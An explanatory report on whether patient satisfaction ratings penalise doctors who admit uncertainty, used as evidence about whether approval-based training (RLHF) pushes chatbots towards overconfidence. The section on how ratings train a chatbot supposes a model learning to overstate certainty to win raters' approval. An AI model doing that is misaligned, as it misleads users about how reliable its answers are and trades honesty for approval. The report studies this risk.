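# Patient satisfaction scores as evidence on whether approval rewards confidence over calibration

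## What patient surveys measure and what calibration means

A patient satisfaction score summarises how patients rate a doctor, a visit or a hospital in a survey. In the United States, the government publishes these scores for most general hospitals. Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, pays hospitals slightly more or less depending on their scores, and many medical groups factor scores into their doctors' pay. Chatbot companies similarly collect people's ratings of a chatbot's answers and use them to train it to give answers that people rate highly.

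Doctors and chatbots can both be rewarded for advice that wins the approval of people who usually know less about the subject, and this can conflict with honesty about doubt. A doctor who thinks a diagnosis is 60% likely can say so or sound sure of it, and the patient may prefer the doctor to sound sure. If people give more approval to advice that sounds sure, rewarding approval will produce overstatement. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and medicine has studied ratings for much longer than the chatbot industry has. Using that research requires understanding what the surveys contain and what counts as overstatement.

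### The questions patients answer

The main American surveys belong to the Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems (CAHPS) family. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality began the programme in 1995, according to the agency's *About the CAHPS Program and Surveys*. The hospital version, HCAHPS, came into national use in 2006 under the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare. CMS first published results in 2008 and began basing part of hospitals' pay on them in October 2012, according to *Impact of Early Admission Surveys on Physicians' Communication Skills* (Bryant, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024).

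HCAHPS now has 32 questions. CMS's *Introduction to HCAHPS Survey Training* (2026) divides them into 22 about the hospital stay, three that let patients skip items that do not apply, and seven about the patient. The scores CMS published in April 2026 came from about 2.32 million completed surveys at 4,349 hospitals.

Three of the questions are about how often doctors treated patients with courtesy and respect, listened carefully, and explained things "in a way you could understand." Patients answer never, sometimes, usually or always. CMS's *Crosswalk of Updated HCAHPS Survey Questions into Publicly Reported Sub-Measures* lists the other questions, which cover nurses, cleanliness, quiet at night, help in getting to the bathroom, new medicines and plans for going home. Patients also rate the hospital from 0 to 10 and say whether they would recommend it to friends and family. AHRQ's *CAHPS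 Clinician and Group Survey 3.0 Measures* lists similar questions for doctors' offices. The communication questions cover whether the doctor explained things clearly, listened, showed respect and spent enough time, and patients also give the doctor an overall rating.

Neither survey has a question about whether the diagnosis was right, how sure the doctor sounded, or whether the doctor had good grounds for sounding that sure. The closest is an HCAHPS question on how often staff described the possible side effects of a new medicine. Hospitals score better on this question when staff tell patients what might go wrong, but a doctor can do that and still overstate the chance that the drug will work.

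AHRQ maintains that these surveys measure experience, and that people confuse this with satisfaction. AHRQ's *What Is Patient Experience?* says satisfaction depends on whether care met the patient's expectations, while experience concerns whether, or how often, something happened. A patient who expected antibiotics and left without them after a long, attentive conversation may be dissatisfied and still truthfully answer that the doctor always listened. According to *Accounting for quality*, the survey developer John Ware argued for replacing the measurement of satisfaction with "patients' reports of what does and does not occur".

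Surveys do not strictly separate reports of what happened from verdicts, though the distinction is useful. A 0-to-10 rating is only a verdict. "Listened carefully" is partly a verdict too, because only the patient can judge it, and a patient who is angry about not getting antibiotics may judge it harshly. Researchers also use "satisfaction" for both kinds of score, so when a study finds that satisfaction fell, or did not, readers need to know which questions the score includes.

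A small project at a Florida hospital gives some idea of what doctors do when they want better scores. Bryant and colleagues asked 41 patients the three HCAHPS questions about doctors within two days of admission, told the medical team which patients had given less than perfect answers, and repeated the questions at discharge. The doctors had attended two lectures and received cards with advice such as knocking before entering, sitting or kneeling, making eye contact, avoiding jargon, and explaining the plan of care. The share of patients who answered "always" to all three questions rose from 44% to 83%. This is weak evidence for the method, because there was no comparison group and patients may warm to their doctors over a stay anyway. None of the eighteen pieces of advice deals with how to tell a patient that the doctor is unsure.

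### How scores reach hospitals and doctors

CMS publishes HCAHPS results on its Care Compare website. It counts only the "top box", the share of patients who chose the most favourable answer ("always" on the frequency questions, 9 or 10 on the overall rating). A patient who answers "usually" adds no more to the score than one who answers "never". If a doctor's frank admission of doubt led a patient to answer "usually" instead of "always", the hospital would lose that patient's whole contribution on that item.

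Medicare's value-based purchasing programme ties a small share of hospital payment to quality measures, including patient ratings. CMS withholds a fixed percentage of every participating hospital's base operating payments, which are roughly the standard amounts Medicare pays per stay. It then pays out the entire sum, with more going to hospitals that score well. The percentage began at 1% in fiscal year 2013 and rose by a quarter of a point a year to 2% in 2017, according to the Quality Reporting Center (2016). It has stayed at 2% since, including for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026). The pool for that year is about $1.9 billion, and HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026) reports an official estimate that 51.7% of hospitals will gain and 48.3% will lose. Most gains and losses are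 small. In fiscal year 2017, the best performer gained slightly more than 4% and the worst lost 1.83%, while payments to about half of all hospitals changed by less than half a percent, according to CMS (2016).

Patient ratings make up 25% of the total score, down from 30% in fiscal year 2014 (Hays, 2015, *Can patients be satisfied to death?*). The other three quarters go to clinical outcomes, safety and cost. *FY 2027 Baseline Measures Report Overview* (Gugliuzza, 2025) describes how hospitals earn points for patient ratings. Six groups of questions currently count, including one on communication with doctors. For each group, a hospital gets up to 10 points for how it compares with other hospitals or up to 9 for improving on its own past results, whichever is higher. The comparison score is zero below the national median and reaches 10 at the average of the top tenth of hospitals. CMS scales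 the six results to a maximum of 80 and adds up to 20 points for consistency.

By this arithmetic, the three questions about doctors carry about 13 of the 100 points for patient ratings, or about a thirtieth of the total score used to allocate a 2% withhold. A patient's view of the doctor may also affect the overall rating, so the real weight is probably somewhat higher. Fiscal year 2027 payments reflect patients who left hospital during 2025, so a doctor who overstated a diagnosis in March 2025 could at most slightly affect the hospital's income nineteen months later.

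Patient satisfaction scores affect individual doctors more directly when employers tie pay to them. Reid, Tom and colleagues (2022), in *Physician Compensation Arrangements and Financial Performance Incentives in US Health Systems*, examined 31 physician organisations between 2017 and 2019. Sixteen based some of their primary care doctors' pay on patient experience or satisfaction. In those organisations, that portion averaged 2.8% of pay and never exceeded 6%. For specialists, 15 of 30 organisations did the same, and the portion averaged 2.1%. Where organisations based pay on the volume of services, that portion averaged more than two thirds. The sample consisted of non-profit groups in four states, chosen for variety, so these are not national estimates, but they do suggest the scale. On a salary of $250,000, 2.8% is $7,000 a year.

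Medicare's scheme for doctors' groups makes the survey optional for most of them. But accountable care organisations in Medicare's Shared Savings Program, whose members take joint responsibility for the cost and quality of care, must report it, according to CMS's *CAHPS for MIPS Survey*. CMS does not endorse using HCAHPS to compare individual staff, because the questions don't name a doctor and the sample for any one doctor is usually too small to be reliable. Some health systems do it anyway, according to *(Dis)Incentivizing Patient Satisfaction Metrics*.

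This makes the financial pressure on any single conversation weak. A patient's visible disappointment probably influences most doctors more than a thirtieth of a hospital's score does. The claim that patients mark doctors down for something therefore needs separate evidence from the claim that doctors change their behaviour because of it.

### Calibration, and a score that makes candour pay

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. If about 70% of the claims a doctor makes with 70% confidence turn out to be true, the doctor is well calibrated at that level. If only half do, the doctor is overconfident, and if nine in ten do, the doctor is underconfident. Calibration is different from caution, because a doctor who answers "hard to say" to everything is underconfident on the easy cases. It is also different from knowledge. A doctor who quotes the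 average chance of pneumonia to every patient with a cough may be perfectly calibrated without helping to identify which patients are more likely to have it.

It takes many claims to see whether someone is calibrated, but a proper scoring rule can score a single claim. Under such a rule, people get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false, so lower scores are better.

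Suppose a doctor's true credence (degree of belief) that an infection is viral is 0.6. If the doctor says 0.6, there is a 60% chance of a cost of 0.4² and a 40% chance of a cost of 0.6²:

0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24

If the doctor says 0.95 instead, the cost is tiny when the infection is viral and large when it is not:

0.6 × 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.9025 = 0.3625

Overstating costs more. This holds in general, because for a true credence p and a stated probability q the expected cost works out as

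p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term reflects how uncertain the matter is, and nothing the doctor says can change it. The second is the square of the misstatement, the difference between q and p, so it is zero only when the two are equal.

Suppose a patient now rates the doctor, penalizing inaccuracy by the Brier score but also liking to hear confidence, and so adding a bonus of b × q whatever the outcome. The doctor's expected rating is the bonus minus the expected Brier penalty. The following comparison of possible statements uses a true credence of 0.6 and b = 0.5.

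| Stated confidence | Expected Brier cost | Bonus for sounding sure | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.2400 | 0.300 | 0.0600 |
| 0.70 | 0.2500 | 0.350 | 0.1000 |
| 0.85 | 0.3025 | 0.425 | 0.1225 |
| 0.95 | 0.3625 | 0.475 | 0.1125 |
| 1.00 | 0.4000 | 0.500 | 0.1000 |

The honest statement now ranks last. The best statement is 0.85, and in general it is p + b/2, up to a ceiling of 1. Any positive bonus raises the best statement above the true credence. A doctor who followed this incentive would be miscalibrated, because claims made with 85% confidence would come true 60% of the time.

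The example assumes that the patient learns the outcome before giving a rating. Often the rating comes first, and a patient who fills in a survey after discharge may never learn whether the diagnosis was right. The accuracy term then drops out of the rating, leaving only the bonus for confidence, so the doctor gets the highest rating by saying "I'm certain".

None of this shows that b is positive. It could be zero, if patients don't care how sure a doctor sounds, or negative, if they respect a doctor who admits doubt. A negative b would give doctors an incentive to understate their confidence. Doctors seldom state their confidence in numbers. They say "it's a virus", "it's most likely a virus" or "I'm not sure". A phrase that weakens a claim, such as "most likely", is called a hedge. When doctors use words, the question is whether people rate the hedged version of a claim lower.

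### How ratings train a chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people are likely to prefer. First, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, or mark a single answer as good or bad. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, so that it can score any answer without a person reading it. In the last step, optimisation, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the language model from changing too much during this step.

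Training can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong one in the chatbot. Suppose that raters who see two equally accurate answers pick the more confident one 60% of the time. A reward model of the usual form represents this as a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, between the two scores. If optimisation runs to completion with the standard penalty, it multiplies the odds of the confident answer by e raised to the gap divided by the penalty's weight. With a weight of 0.1, that is a factor of about 58, so a chatbot that began by giving the two answers equally often would end by giving the confident one about 98% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, and real training usually stops well short of that point. Experiments are needed to establish whether real reward models favour confident answers in this way.

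It also matters who gives the ratings. Paid raters follow written instructions and mostly judge answers to questions they did not ask. A developer can tell them to check facts or mark down unwarranted certainty. Ordinary users react to answers to their own questions, usually without instructions, by clicking a thumbs-up or a heart or by doing nothing. These reactions form a user approval signal when a company uses them to judge or train a chatbot.

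Patients are much more like users than like paid raters, because they had the problem themselves and are judging how someone treated them. They differ from users mainly in who responds. CMS requires a random sample of eligible patients and adjusts the results for each hospital's mix of patients, whereas users who click to give feedback select themselves. Patients also select themselves to some extent, since only 23% of those sampled nationally returned the survey in the July 2026 results from CMS (2026).

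The bigger difference is how the rating is used. A hospital score is averaged over a year, put into a payment formula and passed through managers before it reaches a doctor, who also has professional duties and settled habits. RLHF uses ratings to train the model that writes the answers. A preference that barely affects doctors could therefore change a chatbot substantially.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

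Complaints about patient ratings often run together three claims that can be true or false independently:

- Approval penalises admitted uncertainty. People give a lower rating to an adviser who says "I'm not sure" than to one who sounds certain.
- Approval rewards granted requests. People give a higher rating when they get the prescription, scan or referral they came for.
- Approval goes with higher cost or harm. People who give high ratings turn out to have had more expensive care, or worse health afterwards.

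*Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* describes what is probably the most familiar worry, that doctors will provide care of no clinical benefit because they believe that meeting patients' demands improves their ratings. But a doctor can be completely and justifiably confident that an infection is viral and get a lower rating for refusing an antibiotic, while another can prescribe one and openly doubt that it will help. Patients' ratings of those two visits depend on what they wanted, so they reveal little about how patients respond to doubt.

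Cost and harm are even less direct evidence about calibration. High ratings might go with high spending because doctors give in to requests, because sicker patients see more of their doctors, or for reasons unrelated to anything a doctor said. High ratings can also go with better outcomes. AHRQ cites research that links better patient experience to closer adherence to medical advice and to fewer deaths among patients in hospital after a heart attack.

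Only the claim about admitted uncertainty bears directly on calibration, because it is the only one about the sign of b. A good test of that claim still has to hold the rest of the visit constant. A doctor who says "I'm not sure" may also be less experienced, facing a harder case, or about to order more tests, and a patient could rate the visit lower for any of those reasons.

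## Experiments in which doctors admit they are unsure

Johnson, Levenkron and colleagues (1988), in *Does Physician Uncertainty Affect Patient Satisfaction?*, used film to hold the rest of a visit constant. They randomly assigned 304 patients waiting for appointments at a university hospital clinic in Rochester, New York, to watch one of five versions of a seven-minute consultation. In the film, a woman with a heart murmur needs dental work, and her dentist has sent her to ask whether she should take antibiotics first. In every version, the doctor takes the same history, names the heart defect and ends by prescribing the antibiotic, so a low rating cannot reflect a refused request. The versions differ only during one minute before the prescription.

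Patients then rated the doctor on 19 statements, from 1 (very strongly disagree) to 7 (very strongly agree), and the researchers averaged the answers. Most patients also rated how unsure the doctor had seemed about the antibiotic.

| What the doctor does in the minute that differs | Satisfaction | How unsure he seemed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends the antibiotic and voices no doubt | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Leaves the room without explanation, then prescribes | 5.2 | 2.7 |
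| Admits doubt, checks a computer, then prescribes | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Admits doubt and prescribes anyway | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Admits doubt, checks a textbook, then prescribes | 4.6 | 4.4 |

The doctor got his best ratings when he voiced no doubt. His ratings were clearly lower when he checked a textbook, or when he left the question open and told the patient, "You have nothing to lose." The computer version was rated only 0.2 lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

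Johnson and colleagues included a version in which the doctor leaves the room, because a doctor who does this may be checking a book or asking a colleague. Viewers never learned why he left, and they rated him 5.2, compared with 4.6 for the doctor who checked the book in front of the patient. By these ratings, a doctor does better to look things up where the patient can't see.

The differences are moderate. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.9, so the textbook lowered the doctor's average rating by about two thirds of a standard deviation, though it stayed above the midpoint of the scale. Which film a patient saw explained only 7% of the variation in ratings. But hospital surveys count only the most favourable answers, which can magnify a modest gap. If ratings followed a bell curve with this spread, a fall in the average from 5.2 to 4.8 would cut the share of patients scoring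 6 or above from about 19% to about 9%.

Johnson and colleagues put more weight on how unsure the doctor seemed, which explained 22% of the variation. That figure is less reliable because the study randomly assigned the films but not viewers' impressions of the doctor. A viewer who disliked him for some other reason may also have called him unsure. Doubt alone also can't explain the ranking, since the doctor at the computer seemed almost as unsure as the doctor with the textbook but scored 0.4 higher. Viewers who expected doctors to know the answer to every medical question tended to like the computer version and dislike the textbook version. They may have seen a computer in 1986 as a sign of expertise and a textbook as a sign that the doctor didn't know something he should have.

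The questionnaire also made a lower score likely. One of its 19 statements was "This doctor always seemed to know what he was doing", and another was about doubts over the doctor's ability. A doctor who says he doesn't know will lose points on both almost by definition. HCAHPS has no such questions, so the same admission might lower scores less on a hospital survey. Johnson and colleagues reported only the overall average, so we can't tell whether patients also thought the hesitant doctor was less respectful or worse at explaining.

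### "I'm not sure" and "most likely"

The doctor in the film expressed what researchers call explicit uncertainty, in which a doctor says "I'm not sure" or "I don't know". Uncertainty is implicit when the doctor conveys it through a phrase such as "most likely" or a list of possible diagnoses.

*Patient perspectives on how physicians communicate diagnostic uncertainty* (Bhise, Meyer, Menon and colleagues, 2018) compared three ways a doctor might express uncertainty about a diagnosis. In a large American city, 71 parents each read one of three versions of a short written case about a child who had had abdominal pain for three weeks. The Medical Republic's *The right way to say you're not sure* gives the doctor's wordings as "I'm not sure which disease this is", "it could be this disease or that disease" and "it is most likely this disease".

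Parents who read "I'm not sure" thought the doctor less competent, trusted him or her less and were less inclined to follow the doctor's instructions. The two implicit versions did about equally well. It is less clear whether satisfaction with the visit also differed. AHRQ's summary of the study includes satisfaction among the outcomes that suffered. The researchers measured it, but their abstract lists only competence, trust and adherence.

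The experiment had about 24 parents per version. Allowing for three comparisons, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so two implicit wordings could differ by quite a lot without the researchers noticing. In samples this small, differences that reach significance also tend to be overestimated.

A more basic limit is that all three doctors expressed doubt, so no parent read about a doctor who simply named the disease. The experiment is evidence that parents rate a doctor lower for saying "I'm not sure" than for saying "most likely", but it cannot show that they rate "most likely" as highly as "it is". The versions also differ in how much they tell the parent. "It is most likely this disease" gives a diagnosis that "I'm not sure which disease this is" lacks. Parents may have marked the doctor down for not giving a diagnosis rather than for admitting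 doubt.

Doctors already lean towards the wording that parents preferred. In *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, Cox, Hatfield and Fritz (2024) gave 36 British hospital doctors four written cases and asked what they would tell a typical patient. In all four, doctors implied doubt more often than they stated it, and they rarely acknowledged openly that they had no definite diagnosis. *Clinicians’ tolerance for uncertainty and communication about uncertainty with older adults* reports the same tendency among trainee doctors in consultations with actors. The British doctors gave reasons such as reducing anxiety, building trust and guarding against missed diagnoses, so the study is not evidence that satisfaction scores shaped their habits.

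### An unsure adviser and uncertain advice

Most of the medical experiments mix two kinds of uncertain statement. A doctor can describe their own state of mind ("I'm not sure, but I think it's a virus") or give a probability for the illness ("There is a 60% chance that it's a virus"), which can be graded with the Brier score. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated the two in 11 experiments with 4,806 people.

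Participants received advice and then predicted uncertain events, such as the results of that day's sports games. In most of the experiments they also rated the advice, and in two they chose between advisers. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) describes how the researchers varied the adviser's confidence separately from the certainty of the advice. Advisers meant to sound unsure began with "I am not sure, but I think". Uncertain advice gave a probability ("a 57 percent chance that the Chicago Cubs will win"), called a team "more likely" to win, or predicted a range for the total score.

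People rated the adviser who was "not sure" lower, as earlier research would predict. They did not rate uncertain advice lower than certain advice, and sometimes they rated it higher. When choosing between two advisers, most leaned towards the one whose advice was uncertain. However, people disliked the word "probably", even from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident. In later experiments, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) added confidence intervals, ranges likely to contain the true figure, to numerical forecasts. In all but one experiment, people were more inclined to follow the adviser when the forecast came with an interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

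This changes what a taste for confidence implies for honesty. Suppose again that a patient's rating combines a Brier penalty for inaccuracy with a bonus b for confidence. Now let only a share k of the bonus depend on the probability the doctor states, while the rest depends on the doctor's manner. For a doctor whose true credence is p, the statement with the best expected rating becomes

p + bk/2

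If k is 1, the whole bonus depends on the stated number, and the doctor gains by overstating as before. If k is 0, the doctor does best by stating their true credence, however much patients value confidence, because saying "it's 60% likely to be a virus" in a steady voice can earn the whole bonus. The sports experiments put k near zero for percentages and ranges, and above zero for "probably".

This would also explain the results from Bhise and colleagues, since "most likely this disease" is uncertain advice, while "I'm not sure" describes an unsure adviser. A video experiment comes closer to a direct medical test. In *Effects of communication about uncertainty and oncologist gender on the physician-patient relationship*, Blanch-Hartigan, van Eeden and colleagues (2019) showed former cancer patients in the Netherlands a video of an oncologist who conveyed more or less doubt, either in words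 or through non-verbal behaviour. Non-verbal doubt lowered trust and made viewers more inclined to seek a second opinion. Doubt in words had no detectable effect on either. Patients can apparently hear that the outlook is uncertain without losing trust, as long as the doctor doesn't look unsure.

Sports forecasts are a favourable setting for uncertain advice because everyone knows that nobody can be sure who will win, whereas a patient may think a good doctor would know the diagnosis. Rude (2023) predicted that giving a range instead of a single figure would make an expert less credible when people think the answer is knowable, and more credible when they think it depends on chance. Some medical evidence from Johnson and colleagues points the same way. The more strongly viewers believed that an expert without a definitive answer "probably doesn't know too much", the lower they rated the doctor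 who left his doubt unresolved, though the correlation was weak (−0.24).

People also interpret confidence differently. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, report that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, but not when the situation was highly certain. Even reflective patients may therefore mistake a doctor's hesitation for ignorance if they assume that medicine has settled their question.

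### When the doctor explains the doubt

A newer British experiment tested fuller disclosure and found no penalty. In *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) showed 111 members of the public two videos of the same consultation, in random order. The consultation was about either a headache or a change in bowel habit. In one video the doctor acknowledged diagnostic doubt both explicitly and implicitly, and in the other the doctor did not.

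An estimated 64% of viewers preferred the video in which the doctor expressed more doubt (95% confidence interval 55% to 73%). That video also worried viewers more, by 1.14 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Satisfaction, trust and perceived competence were all slightly higher for the doctor who expressed more doubt, but these differences could be due to chance.

The British study found no significant effect on satisfaction, with a 99% confidence interval from a loss of 0.35 points to a gain of 0.78. The largest penalty within that interval is about 3.5% of the length of the scale. In the American heart-murmur film, the penalty was almost 7% of the scale when the doctor left his doubt unresolved and 10% when he opened the textbook. Imprecision in the British study therefore doesn't explain the difference, which probably lies in what the doctors said or who was watching.

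The American and British results could plausibly differ because of what the doctors said or who was watching. The American doctor said he didn't know whether the drug was needed and then prescribed it. The British doctor discussed other possible diagnoses and the limits of the tests, and viewers who preferred that video most often said they wanted to be better informed. One said that words such as "likely" and "unlikely" made the doctor seem more honest. Others disliked the discussion, including one who felt nervous because the doctor called cancer unlikely without ruling it out. Because the video that expressed more doubt also gave more information, viewers may have liked it for the information despite the doubt. The British study also recruited largely through social media, and about three quarters of its viewers had a university or college education, while about half of the Rochester patients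 had at least some college.

The headline preference also came from people who had seen both videos and so knew what the less forthcoming doctor had left out. Patients can almost never make that comparison. The ratings of each video on its own are closer to a patient survey, and on those the doctors scored about the same.

Hyde (2026), in *Patients might distrust honest doctors*, argues that disclosing uncertainty is an ethical obligation but "often breeds patient distrust". The experiments support a narrower claim, that patients give lower ratings to doctors who look unsure or who say they don't know without explaining further. There is much less evidence that patients give lower ratings to a doctor who explains what is likely, what else it might be and what happens next. Hyde's practical advice is compatible with these findings, since it includes deliberate hedging and realistic expectations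 within a compassionate relationship.

### Doubt in real consultations

Films and written cases leave out the patient's fear and any trust the doctor has already earned. In *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care*, Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on how doctors express doubt in ordinary practice. They found 1,281 studies, of which 19 qualified, and described patients' experiences as mixed. They did not pool the results, and could hardly have done so, because the studies ranged from a survey of thousands of patients to an analysis of a single conversation.

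Some of the findings are also less direct than they look in a summary. For example, the review includes a report that honest, explicit doubt increased families' trust, but this came from interviews with 18 paediatric clinicians, so it reflects what clinicians believe about the families they treat.

In the largest British study in the review, Ogden and colleagues (2002) also asked about beliefs, but included patients as well as doctors. They gave matching questionnaires to 66 general practitioners and 550 patients in south-east England, asking how various ways of showing doubt would affect patients' confidence in the doctor. Most people in both groups thought spoken expressions of doubt would be the most damaging, and patients expected more damage than doctors did. Both groups thought consulting a book or a computer would be harmless or even helpful, but asking a nurse would be harmful.

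Checking a reference may look diligent on its own but ignorant after a doctor admits not knowing. This could explain why the textbook version came last in the heart-murmur film, where the doctor first said that he didn't know, despite the favourable view of books. Patients have also reported losing confidence when specialists seemed unprepared or kept searching the computer, according to *Building Trust in a Newly Established Physician–Patient Relationship*, a review of research on first meetings with doctors.

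One of the phrases that Ogden's patients disliked was "Let's see what happens", which Dahm and colleagues class as implicit, so patients do not always respond well to implicit wording. The phrase gives the patient neither a likely diagnosis nor a sense of the odds, so it has little of what made uncertain advice acceptable in the sports experiments. Ogden and colleagues asked about hypothetical behaviour, so their figures measure what patients think would reduce their confidence in a doctor. Patients may forgive more in a doctor they know, and those who had known their doctor for less time did expect more harm to their confidence.

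Recordings of actual visits show a more favourable response to doctors who express uncertainty. Gordon and colleagues (2000), in *Physician expressions of uncertainty during patient encounters*, taped 43 doctors seeing 216 of their regular patients at a clinic for military veterans in Portland, Oregon. Doctors expressed uncertainty in 71% of visits, and patients were more satisfied when they did. Doctors who expressed uncertainty also made more positive remarks, gave more information and did more to treat the patient as a partner. Once the researchers took these other kinds of talk into account, expressing uncertainty was no longer linked to satisfaction.

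Dahm and colleagues summarise this as greater satisfaction only when doctors combined doubt with positive talk, partnership and information. The analysis doesn't fully support that reading. If the link between doubt and satisfaction disappears after adjustment, the most likely explanation is that patients liked the other talk, and doctors who used more of it also expressed more doubt. To learn whether partnership makes doubt acceptable, researchers would need to compare patients' responses to doubt with and without it. The study is still evidence against a large penalty for doubt in this setting, since patients heard plenty of it from doctors they still rated well. But the patients were all men, averaged 62 years old and already knew their doctors.

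The biggest study found no link between doctors' admissions of doubt and their ratings, but its design could easily have missed one. Epstein and colleagues (2007) surveyed 4,746 patients of 100 American primary care doctors. They also sent each doctor two actors who posed as patients, secretly recorded the visits and said they were worried about "something serious". Doctors who told the actors "I don't know" did not get lower ratings from their real patients. Those patients had not heard the remarks, so the comparison works only if doctors who admit doubt to an actor also admit it to their real patients. The study also had few admissions of doubt to analyze, since "I don't know" was the least frequent response to the actors' worries, according to *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care*, an earlier review. Doctors who responded to the actors with empathy did get higher ratings from their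 own patients, but only when the actors had described vague, hard-to-explain symptoms, according to AHRQ's *Physicians should empathize with patients who are worried*.

### Whether women doctors pay more for doubt

In *When physician-expressed uncertainty leads to patient dissatisfaction*, Cousin and colleagues (2013) suspected that earlier results conflicted because researchers had ignored the doctor's gender. In an experiment, they asked 120 healthy people to imagine being the patient of a male or female doctor who expressed much or little uncertainty. They then filmed 36 doctors with 69 real patients in French-speaking Switzerland and counted the doctors' expressions of uncertainty. In both studies, more expressed uncertainty was linked to lower satisfaction only when the doctor was a woman, and in the real consultations only when the patient was also a man.

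The researchers had predicted this pattern, which makes it more credible than one found by searching the data afterwards. But the 69 patients were divided among four combinations of doctor and patient gender, leaving about 17 in each, and other studies had different results. In *Is it good to express uncertainty to a patient?* by Blanch, Hall and colleagues (2009), 244 people rated recordings of medical students seeing actors who played patients. Students who expressed doubt more often got lower ratings for satisfaction and liking, and the relationship was stronger for men. The Dutch study using oncologist videos found no effect of the doctor's gender on trust. Women doctors may be judged more harshly for expressing doubt in some settings, but these three studies do not establish a general rule.

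### Whether the doctor had reason to be unsure

Someone who gives a hesitant medical student a low rating may be judging correctly. Students who know less probably say "I don't know" more often, and nobody can tell from the recordings which students are honest and which are ill-prepared. If less skilled doctors voice more doubt, a patient with no other way to judge skill can reasonably treat doubt as a warning sign. This becomes a problem when the doctor knows as much as a colleague but is more candid about what nobody could know from the available evidence.

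To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to know how confident the doctor should have been, and none of the studies in which patients rated doctors measured that. In the heart-murmur film, both the textbook and the computer confirm that the patient needs antibiotics, so the doctor who voiced no doubt was right. Johnson and colleagues made no version in which he is equally sure but the book proves him wrong, so their study shows only that patients preferred a confident, correct doctor to a doubtful, correct one.

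Cox and colleagues gave 36 British hospital doctors cases in which the diagnosis was uncertain. In one, irritable bowel syndrome was the most likely explanation for a man's symptoms, but no test could confirm it. Some doctors called it the most likely diagnosis, while others told the patient that he had it. In another case, a brain scan had made a bleed very unlikely without excluding it completely, and one doctor said that the scan had ruled it out. The definite diagnosis and the claim about the scan were both more certain than the evidence justified. A reward for confidence would encourage this kind of miscalibration, but no patients rated these doctors, so the study cannot show whether overstating their certainty would have raised their ratings.

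The sports experiments come closest to testing approval and calibration together, because the researchers based the advice on betting markets. An adviser who gave the Cubs a 57% chance of winning was reporting a well-founded probability, while one who said they would win was overstating it. People did not penalise advisers for giving the 57% figure. No comparable medical experiment has given patients well-founded percentages from one doctor and inflated ones from another.

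The timing of the ratings also matters, because viewers in the experiments gave theirs within minutes, before any diagnosis could turn out to be wrong. Real patients sometimes learn later that a diagnosis was mistaken. Cox and Fritz (2025), in *In Defence of Causing Patients to Worry*, cite research on missed cancers in which patients had often accepted an early, mistaken diagnosis of something harmless as final. In focus groups on serious illness, described in *What Should We Aim for when Addressing Uncertainty from Serious Illness?*, one patient was angry at not having been told: "I just wish people would come clean and say they're uncertain". Patients who have had these experiences might reward candour that they would have marked down right after the appointment, but only if they learn that the doctor had doubts.

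## The 2012 study linking satisfaction to higher spending and deaths

Experiments on how patients react to doubt end within minutes, so they cannot show whether high ratings are associated with good health. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) followed patients for years and reported that the most satisfied were more likely to die during that time. The finding drew national attention in the United States.

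The 2012 study used data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, in which federal interviewers question a national sample of households over two years about their health, medical care and costs. It covered 51,946 adults who had visited a doctor or clinic at least once in the previous year. During their first year in the survey, they answered five CAHPS questions about all the doctors and other clinicians they had seen in the past 12 months. Four were the usual CAHPS questions about communication, including listening and time spent. In the fifth, they rated all their health care from 0 to 10.

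Fenton and colleagues averaged the five answers and divided people into four groups from least to most satisfied. They then compared the groups' medical care and costs in the second year. For the 36,428 people who had joined by 2005, they also searched death records through the end of 2006, an average follow-up of 3.9 years.

The comparisons adjust for age, sex, race, education, income, insurance, smoking, chronic diseases, self-rated health, and the care people used in the first year. Each figure below is relative to the least satisfied quarter of patients.

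| Outcome | Second quarter | Third quarter | Most satisfied | 95% confidence interval for the most satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of any emergency visit | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.84 to 1.00 |
| Odds of any hospital admission | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 1.02 to 1.23 |
| Total spending | +4.5% | +4.2% | +8.8% | +1.6% to +16.6% |
| Spending on prescription drugs | +2.6% | +7.8% | +9.1% | +2.3% to +16.4% |
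| Hazard of death | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.26 | 1.05 to 1.53 |
| Hazard of death, excluding the sickest | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.44 | 1.10 to 1.88 |

A hazard ratio compares the death rates of two groups, so 1.26 means a 26% higher death rate. The last row leaves out people who called their health poor or had at least three chronic diseases.

The 26% higher hazard of death among the most satisfied patients corresponds to about nine extra deaths per 1,000 people over almost four years, with a confidence interval from about two to about 18. This estimate assumes that the groups differed only as the hazard ratios indicate, in which case about 3.5% of the least satisfied and 4.4% of the most satisfied would have died. Overall, 1,396 people (3.8%) died during the follow-up.

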